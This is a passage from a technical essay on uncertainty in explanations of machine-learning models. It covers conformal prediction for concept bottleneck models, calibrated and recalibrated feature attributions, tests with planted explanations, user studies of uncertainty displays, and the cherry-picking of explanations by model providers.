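Statements about presence come closest to meeting all four requirements. A person can look at the wing, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues have already measured calibration errors for concept probabilities. The main obstacle is that the usual bird labels describe the species, not the photograph. A label also can't show whether 0.6 was the right probability for one wing, so nobody can check case by case whether a probability interval like CREDENCE's contains the right value.

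*xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three things an importance score can describe: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer, a concept's contribution to the fitted model's score is exact and needs no interval. To check an interval for the learning procedure, a researcher can retrain the model and count how often the interval contains the new values. An interval for the process that generated the data is harder to check because the true value is usually unknown.

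To check whether BC-LLM's inclusion probabilities are calibrated, researchers would need many prediction problems for which the right concepts are already known. More patients for the same problem would not help, because a hospital may have thousands of patients but only one answer to the question of which concepts best predict readmission.

"This prototype is why" could mean that the prototype added the most points, which a reader can calculate exactly, or that the label would change without the prototype, which a developer can check by removing it. It could also mean that the network responds to the bird's head, or that a retrained network would use a similar prototype. These claims can deserve very different degrees of confidence, so a single percentage beside a prototype has no clear meaning.

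### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction can attach a guaranteed rate to some of these statements. For the question of whether a wing is striped, the procedure for 90% coverage is:

1. Hold out 99 photographs that the model did not train on, each with a correct label for the wing.
2. Give each photograph a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct answer. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
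3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new photograph, calculate the score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.65. If the model gives "striped" a probability of 0.95, the scores are 0.05 for "striped" and 0.95 for "plain", so the set contains only "striped". If the probability is 0.60, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, so the set contains both answers.

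The set contains the right answer 90% of the time because, before anyone looks, the new photograph's score for its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The probability that it is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score is therefore 90/100, and ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that its probabilities are calibrated, so a bad detector has the same coverage but larger sets.

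The argument assumes that the photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out photographs, so the long-run coverage for one set of 99 typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Qian and colleagues found that larger held-out sets gave more stable error rates.

### What the guarantees cover

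For a concept model, Qian and colleagues use a score that sums the differences between the predicted and true concept values, with an adjustable weight on the concepts that the model ranks lower. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain the input's true concepts at the chosen rate.

With an allowed error of 10%, the measured error was 9.4% on handwritten digits and 9.1% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A simpler method that relied on the network's probabilities missed a 5% target on CIFAR-100, with an error of 7.3%. But the "concepts" in these tests were ordinary classes. For the digits, the network predicted a range such as 4 to 5, and the concept was the digit itself. On CIFAR-100, the concept "baby" explained the label "people". Each image therefore had only one true concept, so the tests don't show how large the sets would be for an image with several, such as a woodpecker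 whose crown, wing and belly all need describing.

For prototype networks, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no true explanation is available, so they use the label instead. Their score is the smallest change in the distances to the prototypes that would make the network confidently predict the correct label. If the woodpecker's distances need hardly any change, the score is close to zero. The scores of the held-out photographs then set the cut-off for which labels are plausible for a new bird. The guarantee therefore covers the species, not whether any prototype is the right reason for it.

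#### Concept labels from a language model

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, from February 2026, uses a related technique to label training images without human annotators. A language model lists typical features of each class. An object detector looks for these features in each image and gives each match a confidence. The method keeps the matches above a threshold, which it sets so that three average losses stay within chosen limits:

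- **Discriminability:** how weakly the kept concepts match the image, compared with the concepts of all other classes.
- **Coverage:** how far the class's candidate concepts are in meaning from the nearest kept concept.
- **Diversity:** how much of the variety in the candidate list is missing from the kept concepts.

"Coverage" here does not refer to how often a set contains the truth. To guarantee an average loss of at most α on new images, the method requires an average loss of at most α − (1 − α)/N on N held-out images. For example, if α is 0.2 and N is 1,000, the average loss on the held-out images must be at most 0.1992. On CIFAR-10, the method's discriminability loss was 0.68, within the limit of 0.7, while two earlier methods had losses of 0.88 and 0.99.

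The guarantee covers these three averages, but not whether a concept is in the image. Keeping an extra concept can never raise any of the losses, even if the concept is false. If the detector wrongly finds yellow eyes on a dark-eyed bird, keeping "yellow eyes" makes the set look better by all three measures. The limits determine how many concepts the method has to keep, and only the detector's confidence removes false ones. The paper shows an example in which the method removed "yellow eyes", but nothing guarantees how often this happens.

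#### Prototypes made of concepts

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), the conformal score is the total difference between the predicted concept values and the correct class's prototype of ones and zeros. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every class whose prototype is close enough to the predicted values. The guarantee covers the class label, so it could hold even if most of the detected concepts were wrong.

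On birds, the sets contained the right species for only about 44% of photographs, against a target of 95%. The paper reports a "set accuracy" of 94.97%, but this must refer only to the 46.7% of photographs that got a non-empty set. The other 53.3% got an empty set, which never contains the right species. The same calculation for RIVAL10, a dataset of everyday objects, gives 94.6%, close to the target.

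The paper reports that accuracy on birds was much lower on test photographs than on training photographs. If the model had trained on the photographs used to set the cut-off, their scores would have been too low, and the cut-off too strict for new birds. Whatever the cause, the held-out and test photographs can't have been exchangeable, because a gap this large would be practically impossible if they were.

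### Averages, shifts and several concepts at once

Coverage of exactly 90% is still an average over inputs. If 95% of photographs show common birds with 92% coverage, the other 5% could show rare birds with only 52% coverage. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each species, but this requires enough held-out photographs of each. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine per species, and the bird collection has about 59 per species for all purposes.

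The guarantee also no longer holds if the population changes. If the held-out photographs come from gardens and a park later uses the model with trail cameras, the scores of correct answers may exceed the old cut-off much more than 10% of the time.

An explanation usually includes several concepts, and guaranteeing coverage for each one doesn't guarantee the same coverage for all of them together. If ten concepts each have a prediction set with 90% coverage and their errors are independent, all ten sets contain the right answer only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

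One solution is to divide the allowed error equally among the concepts. For 90% joint coverage of ten concepts, each concept needs 99% coverage. For the 112 bird concepts, each needs about 99.91%, which requires at least 1,119 held-out photographs. With fewer, the cut-off is infinite and every set contains both "present" and "absent".

In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) shrink the sets using the logical rules that connect concepts to labels. Their method, COCOCO, first builds a set of possible concept combinations and a set of possible labels. It then removes every combination that doesn't lead to a label in the label set, and every label that no remaining combination supports. For example, if the label set for the sum of two digits contains only 12 and 13, COCOCO removes the pair (4, 6).

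The table shows how often each set contained the right combination and how many combinations it contained on average. Both sets were meant to contain the right combination 90% of the time.

| Data | Model's single best guess | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 91%, 5.3 combinations | 83%, 2.9 combinations |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 18% | 90%, 75.1 combinations | 83%, 53.5 combinations |
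| Digit pairs, trained without concept labels | 13% | 100%, 100 combinations | 90%, 12.1 combinations |

Coverage can fall below 90% because COCOCO may remove the right concepts when the label set is wrong. If the rules are correct and complete, the guarantee after removal is 80%, because the two allowed error rates of 10% add up. The "90%" that a user sees in the settings is therefore not the guarantee for the final explanation.

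The digit dataset encourages reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong meanings. Before removal, every set contained all 100 possible pairs. Such sets reflect the uncertainty accurately but rule nothing out. They are still better than a confident wrong answer, and they show that held-out concept labels can reveal a shortcut that the training labels do not.

In another version, the user chooses the maximum size of the sets and the method computes the coverage it can guarantee. It uses e-values, scores that average at most 1 for the true answer, so a high score is evidence against an answer. This avoids dividing the allowed error among the concepts. On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two labels and five concept combinations. The sets contained 3.57 combinations on average and included the right one 89% of the time, above the guaranteed average of 77%.

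### Guarantees for importance

Claims about a model's behavior can be easier to check than claims about birds, because a computer can rerun the model. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) tests the claim that a region of the image is sufficient for the model's prediction by setting all other pixels to a fixed baseline value and checking whether the predicted label stays the same. This test doesn't require knowing the "true" explanation, which Alkhatib and Lowry say earlier conformal methods for attributions did.

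For each held-out image, the method finds the highest threshold at which pixels with higher attribution scores still produce the same label. The conformal step turns these thresholds into one threshold for new images. This guarantees, at the chosen rate, that the displayed region contains a sufficient set of pixels, but the region as a whole may not be sufficient. For example, a woodpecker's head alone might produce the right label, while the head plus part of a branch produces another.

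Alkhatib and Lowry acknowledge that even an explainer with random scores can satisfy the guarantee by returning almost the whole image, so they also compare explainers by the size of the region. Across six image datasets, FastSHAP, a neural network that learns to estimate SHAP values, gave the best combination of reliability and small regions.

Intervals for Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, can cover different things. *The Explanation Game* (2019) calculates confidence intervals for the error from random sampling. Like those from BayesLIME, these intervals concern one model and one definition of importance. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses conformal prediction to find a range that contains a feature's Shapley value for a new input. Suppose we have the crown's Shapley value for each of 99 photographs. The range from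 the 5th smallest to the 95th smallest will contain the next photograph's value 90% of the time.

This range describes how the crown's importance varies between birds, not how uncertain it is for one bird. If a programming error doubled every Shapley value, the range would also double and still have 90% coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives coverage results for the importance of whole types of input, such as text or images, including for populations that give some cases more weight than before. Its intervals also concern importance as a Shapley value defines it.

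A guarantee about retraining is also possible for a single photograph. A developer could train 19 CBMs in the same way with different random seeds and report the lowest and highest contribution of "red crown" to the species score. By the same counting argument used for interchangeable heads in CREDENCE, the range would contain a twentieth model's contribution at least 18/20, or 90%, of the time. This holds for each photograph separately because only the models vary. The range covers only the variation from random seeds, and training 19 image networks takes a lot of compute. But the statement "a retrained model would give the crown between 0.4 and 3.1 points" would have a clear truth condition and a justified level of confidence.

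### Calibrating the predictions behind an explanation

A different approach is to calibrate the model's probabilities and then compute the explanation from them. Calibrated Explanations, a post-hoc method, does this and gives each feature's importance an interval. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and introduces a faster version.

For classification, the method uses Venn-Abers calibration. It adds the new case to the held-out data with the label "no" and fits a curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies. It then does the same with the label "yes". The two curves give a low and a high probability for the new case. One of them used the correct label, although nobody knows which. The method combines them into a single estimate:

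p = high / (1 − low + high)

Suppose a woodpecker photograph gets a range of 0.78 to 0.88 and an estimate of 0.80. When the method changes the crown color, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.55 and the estimate becomes 0.50. The importance of the crown is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Subtracting each end of the new range from 0.80 gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.35 for that importance.

The interval treats the original 0.80 as certain. Combining the extremes of both ranges would give 0.23 to 0.43. A more basic problem is that calibration applies to cases like those in the held-out data. The bird with the altered crown doesn't exist and has no correct species label, so its 0.50 has no frequency to match. The method also doesn't specify a true importance that the interval should contain 90% of the time.

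Löfström and colleagues tested speed, stability across random seeds, and robustness to retraining, but not coverage. Their fast version took an average of 0.002 seconds per explanation, down from 0.22. It saves time by altering the held-out data once in advance instead of altering each new case. For ordinary regression, this gives every case the same relative feature weights, so they consider the fast version clearly useful only for probabilities. Such weights would be very stable but would show little about any particular case.

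#### Recalibrating for altered inputs

Decker, Tresp and Buettner address the altered inputs directly. Methods such as LIME and SHAP depend on the model's outputs for inputs with hidden features, where probabilities are often badly calibrated. They prove that the measured predictive power of a set of features S is

v(S) = baseline bias + I(f_S; Y) − calibration error of f_S

where f_S is the model's output when only the features in S are visible. The mutual information I(f_S; Y) is how much that output reveals about the label. The baseline bias comes from the output with every feature hidden, so it is the same for all sets.

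Calibration errors can therefore change a ranking. Suppose the output reveals 0.50 units of information when only the crown is visible and 0.40 when only the wing is. If the calibration errors are 0.20 and 0.05, the measured power is 0.30 for the crown and 0.35 for the wing, plus the same bias for both, so the wing ranks first.

ReCalX groups altered inputs by the share of hidden features and fits a separate correction for each group. Each correction divides the model's raw scores by a constant, as in Guo and colleagues' method, so the predicted label stays the same. For one image network, a vision transformer, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error on altered inputs from 0.262 to 0.008, while the usual correction, which is fitted only on unaltered images, raised it to 0.306.

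The explanations also improved by several measures. They changed less when the input changed slightly. On an electricity price dataset, Decker and colleagues removed each explanation's three highest-ranked features and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the ranking from ReCalX and by 24% with the original ranking, so ReCalX had identified features that were more useful. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), found better agreement with the image regions that people consider important and with the location of the object. These tests are weaker because a network may really use the background.

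The theory is much weaker for individual explanations. With probability 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 log(1/δ))

At 95% confidence, the second term of the bound alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore gives no information about these Shapley values, however well calibrated the model is.

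ReCalX makes the inputs to an explanation more reliable, but it doesn't attach a confidence to any explanatory statement. Calibrated Explanations attaches intervals but doesn't define what would make a statement about importance true, and combining it with ReCalX wouldn't supply that definition. A perfectly calibrated model can also predict for the wrong reasons. In the two-weight example, the woodpecker's 95% probability could be perfectly calibrated even though the crown would be the reason in only half of the retrained models.

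### Tests with planted explanations

Where nobody can observe the right explanation, researchers can create data for which they know it. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests an interpretable model of moral choices about humanitarian aid on an artificial population, connects this approach to simulation-based calibration. In a version for concept selection, a researcher would:

1. choose a few concepts at random and use them to simulate an outcome for real or artificial cases;
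2. run the selection method without revealing the chosen concepts;
3. record each concept's stated probability and whether it was one of the chosen ones;
4. repeat this many times and compare the stated probabilities with the frequencies.

With 200 independent statements at 90% confidence, the standard error of the measured frequency is about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish 90% from 80%. Feng and colleagues' simulation with five known facts about patients contains the first two steps for BC-LLM. Repeating it with different facts would test whether the inclusion probabilities are calibrated.

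*AllotNet* notes that planted structure can be provably impossible to recover when it is too weak. In that case, a good method should report low confidence, and its failure to find the structure in such a test should not count as poor calibration.

The planted fact can also be the wrong kind because it describes the data rather than the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses images containing simple block shapes and counts a pixel as important if it has a statistical relationship with the label.

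These two standards can conflict. Suppose a crown pixel records the bird's color plus the brightness of the scene, and a background pixel records only the brightness. A good model subtracts the background pixel from the crown pixel, so a correct explanation of the model should give the background pixel a large weight. A benchmark based on the data would mark that explanation as an error because the background pixel has no relationship with the species.

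*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the conflict by pairing artificial data with neural networks that the researchers build by hand, so they know exactly how each network uses its inputs. It warns that a trained network may not use the features the data were designed to make important. Building the networks by hand removes this uncertainty but makes them less like the networks that people deploy.

Results transfer better when the test keeps more of the real problem. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests methods for auditing language models, starts with real answers from three models and adds known effects to them. Some versions contain no added interaction between personal attributes, so every interaction that a method finds there is a false positive. Bird photographs with altered leg colors also combine real data with a known change.

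Failing a planted test is stronger evidence about a method than passing one. If 90% intervals contain the planted value only 60% of the time under favorable conditions, there is little reason to trust them on real data. Passing supports a method only for problems like the simulated ones. The reference population is the simulator's output, and real photographs may contain correlations, label errors and missing concepts that the simulator left out.

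### Whether importance has a true value

Some critics would object that confidence in a feature's importance can't be calibrated, because there is no fact for it to match. They could cite *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), which argues that many popular methods define the problem they are supposed to solve only through their own algorithm. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't define which features would be correct to highlight. If so, an interval like BayesLIME's can be calibrated only as a prediction of what LIME itself would output with more samples.

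The same paper also points toward an answer by calling for formal definitions and tests on data with known explanations. *Null importance* (2026) develops this by examining what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. It could mean that removing the feature wouldn't make predictions worse, or that changing the feature wouldn't change the outcome. Each definition describes a fact about a population, which a method can estimate correctly or incorrectly. The paper treats importance as a family of questions rather than looking for one correct definition.

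This reply rebuts the claim that calibration is impossible. Once a definition of importance is fixed, "the crown's importance is between 2 and 4" is true or false, even if it is hard to find out which. But the stated confidence applies only to that definition. In the two-weight example, suppose the deployed model has weights (3, 0). The statement "the crown contributes 3 points" warrants 100% confidence if it is about this model, and 50% if it is about what a retrained model would do. Neither figure is the probability that red crowns distinguish woodpeckers from other birds.

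The objection is still partly valid because the definitions that are easiest to test may not match what people want to know. A defendant who asks why a court's software predicted a new arrest may want to know whether one fewer prior offense would have changed the prediction. A calibrated interval for a Shapley value doesn't answer that question, but rerunning the model with the lower number does. If the model is deterministic, that answer needs no interval.

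## Ways of reporting an uncertain explanation and whether they help

Even a well-calibrated statement about a model's reasons helps only if readers understand it and make better decisions with it. Both depend partly on the form of the report. Take the woodpecker model whose training data leave two settings of the weights equally plausible, (3, 0) and (0, 3). Suppose that several concept detectors all find a red crown and a striped wing in the photograph. The prediction "red-bellied woodpecker, 95%" could then come with any of these reports:

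| Form | Report | What it can express | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bar on each score | Red crown 1.5 ± 1.5, striped wing 1.5 ± 1.5 | How much each contribution varies between plausible models | One contribution rises exactly when the other falls |
| Sampled alternatives | Crown 3 and wing 0 in 11 of 20 models, crown 0 and wing 3 in the other 9 | Which reasons occur together, and how often | Rare reasons that the sample missed |
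| Credal interval | Striped wing is present with a probability of 0.95 to 0.99 | Disagreement about whether the marking is there | Whether the marking matters to the prediction |
| Set of concepts | The prediction depends on the crown, the wing or both | Which reasons could replace each other | How much each one contributes |
| Declared tie | Crown and wing rank equally | The data don't settle the order | Whether every model uses both markings or each model uses only one |
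| No explanation | The label alone, or no answer at all | At most, that the doubt was too great to report a reason | Everything else |

None of these forms covers uncertainty about what a detector responds to. All six reports would be the same whether the "striped wing" detector responded to striped wings or to the shape of the beak.

### Error bars on reasons that replace each other

Each error bar in the first row correctly gives a mean and a standard deviation, but the two bars don't show that the contributions always add up to 3. A reader who combines the two low ends gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. The two high ends give a score of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. Both plausible models give a probability of 95%.

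The negative covariance cancels the variances, but a reader who knows some statistics might add the variances alone and conclude that the total is 3 ± 2.1.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) encountered a similar confusion in *Show or Suppress?* when they interviewed people about a model that rates wine. One person noticed that the uncertainties of the separate reasons didn't add up to the total uncertainty. The researchers explained that the squared uncertainties add up instead, which is true only if the errors are independent.

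A better report would be "the crown and the wing together contribute 3 points, and either could account for all of them". Sampled alternatives show the same pattern, although a small sample can miss rare reasons.

### When the recipient is another model

*Tell Me How Sure You Are*, from November 2026, tested whether foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, classify images better if they know how certain the supplied attributes are. Each test compared two prompts that listed the same attributes, but only one prompt gave a certainty for each attribute. The certainties came from three sources:

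- **Birds (7 to 9 species):** the original annotators' answers of "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".
- **Scenes (4 kinds, such as parks and supermarkets):** scores from a vision-language model for how well each attribute matches the image.
- **Skin lesions (malignant or not):** the confidence of classifiers trained to detect each clinical finding.

Three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters received only the text. They were scored by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged over the classes. Adding the certainties raised this score by 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points on birds, 5.9 to 26.2 on scenes and 0.3 to 9.1 on skin lesions. Two other models that also received the photograph gained much less, and their scores on birds changed by −0.1 to 2.1 points.

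The researchers then listed the ten scene attributes in random order and, in one condition, shuffled the scores among them. The last column shows the no-score result from the main experiment, in which they apparently listed the attributes from best match to worst.

| Model | Random order, no scores | Random order, correct scores | Random order, shuffled scores | Ranked order, no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
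| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Correct scores helped much more than shuffled ones, so the models used the link between each score and its attribute. But two of the three models did even better with a ranked list without scores. Listing the most certain attributes first may therefore work as well as giving the scores.

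Scores also reduced the errors caused by weak evidence. When the list grew from three attributes to ten, 18 correct answers became wrong without scores, compared with 7 with them.

These experiments show that uncertainty about presence is useful to a recipient, especially one that can't look at the photograph. They don't test uncertainty about a model's weights or whether the recipient becomes suitably cautious. On skin lesions, the two models examined for this gave slightly less certain answers on average after the extra information corrected their mistakes.

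### What studies of people have measured

There is much less evidence about how people respond to uncertain explanations. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a survey of human perception and modeling approaches, reported a lack of studies in which people see an explanation together with its uncertainty. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI*, a 2026 literature review, says that research on how uncertainty passes from data and models to human decisions is still fragmented.

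The wine study is the closest controlled test. Participants decided whether to accept a wine based on five chemical measurements, some of which were uncertain. A model estimated the wine's quality, and an explanation listed how many points each measurement added or subtracted. One version of the explanation, Show, gave the uncertainty of each contribution. Another, Suppress, moved credit away from the uncertain measurements. The analysis covered 131 people, who each tried two of five versions on 15 wines per version.

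| | Ordinary explanation | Show | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 seconds | 18.3 seconds | No significant change |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (not significant) | 13.9 |
| Trust, from −3 to 3 | 1.35 | No significant change | 1.92 |
| Confidence, from −3 to 3 | 1.22 | No significant change | 1.74 |
| Helpfulness, from −3 to 3 | 1.86 | No significant change | 2.26 |

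In Wang, Zhang and Lim's study, people who were shown the uncertainty took about 20% longer and got no measurable benefit. But the study deliberately used wines that the model rated accurately, so it can't show whether uncertainty helps people reject a bad prediction, which is one of the main reasons to report it. The study also covered only uncertainty in the measurements, not uncertainty about how much weight each measurement should have.

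Suppression looks better in the table, but it changes the explanation rather than just reporting it more clearly. In a concept bottleneck model, the crown's contribution is a number that the model used. Reducing that number because the crown is blurry would make the explanation false unless the model's calculation changed too. Wang, Zhang and Lim developed one technique that changes only the explainer and another that retrains the model.

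In separate interviews with 12 people, some found the uncertainties useful for understanding the model, and one found them too much information. Another became less sure of the total after seeing its uncertainty split into parts, although the total uncertainty was the same. One woman believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its rating. The explanation gave the taint −0.1 points with an uncertainty of 1.0. That uncertainty allowed her to keep her belief, and she raised her own estimate by a full point.

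Several newer studies concern the uncertainty of predictions, not explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing participants the uncertainty of a forecast made them less confident in their decisions. Their confidence was unrelated to their performance, so the drop was not evidence of worse decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. Average confidence was practically the same in all three groups, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. *The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025) surveyed 131 medical students and found that the two techniques made AI more usable, but students needed the uncertainty put into clinical context.

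*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested formats that uncertainty reports could use. It examined counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the prediction to change, with either single values or ranges of values. Only the version with ranges significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust compared with no explanation. This doesn't establish that ranges are better than single values, because one version can have a significant effect when the other doesn't, even if the two hardly differ.

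*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) included a format that apparently gives arguments both for and against a language model's answer. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers in this format and 58.0% when the explanation apparently argued only for the answer. They also accepted fewer right answers (67.7% compared with 74.0%), and the 95% intervals overlap. The two-sided format may have made people more skeptical in general without helping them recognize errors.

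The argument for showing uncertainty is still strong in principle. A birder who sees only "red crown: 3 points" cannot know that an equally plausible model would ignore the crown. But *Uncertainty in XAI* warns that complicated uncertainty information can confuse people or cause "paralysis by analysis", and the wine study gives some reason to worry about the downsides. Uncertainty is probably most worth showing when it could change what the reader does next.

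### Asking a person to confirm a concept

A model can also turn its uncertainty into a question. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, add a safeguard to a concept bottleneck model that withholds doubtful predictions and asks a person about particular concepts. Its purpose is similar to that of CREDENCE's routing of ambiguous cases and the Rashomon slice's questions to an expert. For a yes-or-no label, it works like this:

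1. The concept detectors give each concept k a probability qₖ of being present.
2. The label predictor gives a probability for every combination of present and absent concepts. The safeguard averages these, weighting each by the probability of the combination.
3. If the average is between τ and 1 − τ, the model abstains.
4. For each concept in the withheld cases, the safeguard calculates how much a person's answer is likely to change the average. It sends the concepts with the highest values to a person until a budget runs out:

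Gain = qₖ(1 − qₖ) × (average if present − average if absent)²

If the probabilities are calibrated, at least a share 1 − τ of the predictions that the model does make will be right.

Suppose "red crown" has a probability of 0.9 and "striped wing" has 0.6. The label predictor gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.98 with both markings, 0.70 with only the crown, 0.30 with only the wing and 0.02 with neither. The weighted average is 0.80, so with τ = 0.1 the model abstains. The gain is 0.042 for the crown and 0.019 for the wing, so the safeguard queries the crown first.

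However, the model abstains whatever the answer is, because the average becomes 0.87 if the crown is present and 0.19 if it is absent. Confirming a striped wing would have raised the average to 0.91, enough for a prediction. The formula measures how far the probability is likely to move but doesn't account for whether it will cross the threshold.

Joren and colleagues tested the method with τ = 0.05 and a confirmation budget of 20%. The table shows the share of test images that received a prediction:

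| Data | Ordinary CBM | Ordinary CBM, random confirmations | Safeguard, no confirmations | Safeguard, chosen confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 17.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatchers | 26.9% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 0.0% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 52.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Choosing the questions helped a lot on the first three datasets and not at all on the fourth, at least at this strict threshold. The columns use the same threshold but may differ in accuracy, so a higher share isn't necessarily better.

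No people took part in the experiment, and the "confirmations" were the dataset's own labels. The method assumes that an expert can always verify a concept correctly, but Collins and colleagues found that real answers about bird photographs are often uncertain. The safeguard also checks only how sure the model is of the label. The woodpecker with two equally plausible reasons has a probability of 95%, so with τ = 0.1 the model would make the prediction without asking anything.

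### Choosing a convenient explanation

When many explanations are available, the person who reports one may have an interest in which one it is. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's true criterion. In one of their examples, a bank rejects a woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are:

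- earning €28,000 and being a man;
- earning €26,000, having a permanent contract and being 31.

If the bank prefers explanations with the fewest changes, it should report the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters. But the second is slightly closer to the applicant by a common measure of distance, so the bank could look at both, choose the second, and then claim that it had always planned to choose by distance.

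An auditor would have trouble proving that a provider chose explanations by a different criterion from the one it stated. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that mention sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first 10 cases showed a discrepancy, but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10 random cases would miss the deception 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding it. Even with full access to the code, an auditor couldn't see which other criteria or runs the provider tried and left out.

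A concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer gives a developer less room to choose among explanations, because each prediction has only one list of contributions. But the developer can still choose among equally accurate models. *X Hacking* (2024) calls this "X-hacking" and demonstrates it with AutoML, software that trains many models automatically. On several familiar datasets, some of the models reversed the apparent effect of a chosen feature. The paper also found that some features' effects are harder to reverse, and that a search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time.

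Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a measure of the risk:

XHack = 1 − (largest share of good models that have the same feature among their top k)

On 28 datasets, the typical value was close to zero for the program AutoGluon at small tolerances and clearly higher for another program, H2O. Part of the gap may come from the method, which measured importance differently for H2O's neural networks than for most other models.

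A score of zero can also allow manipulation without a loss of performance, although Woźnica and colleagues state that it rules this out. If all good bird models have the crown among their top three concepts, the score is zero even if the other two concepts vary freely. The developer couldn't hide the crown, but could still choose whether the wing appears.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixed procedures are a better safeguard against cherry-picking than trying to detect it afterward. For the woodpecker, a developer could publish the class of models, the random seeds, and the rules for choosing a model and breaking ties. The developer would have to do this before seeing any explanations, ideally by registering the rules with someone else. Otherwise, the developer could publish whichever procedure gave the most convenient result.

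The other remedy, reporting the whole set of good models, reduces the need to trust the developer's choice. Woźnica and colleagues' software does this with a chart of feature importance for every good model. But across the ten animal classifiers in the Rashomon slice, 59 different concepts ranked among the most important, far more than most people could use. In *Position*, Przemyslaw Biecek and Wojciech Samek distinguish developers, who can work with complex explanations, from customers and patients, who need simple ones.

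The full set therefore seems best suited to auditors and developers. A rejected applicant would benefit more from the deployed model's own reasons, with a short note if other good models would have given a different main reason. Whether that note appears depends on which models count as good, so the developer would also have to set the tolerance in advance.
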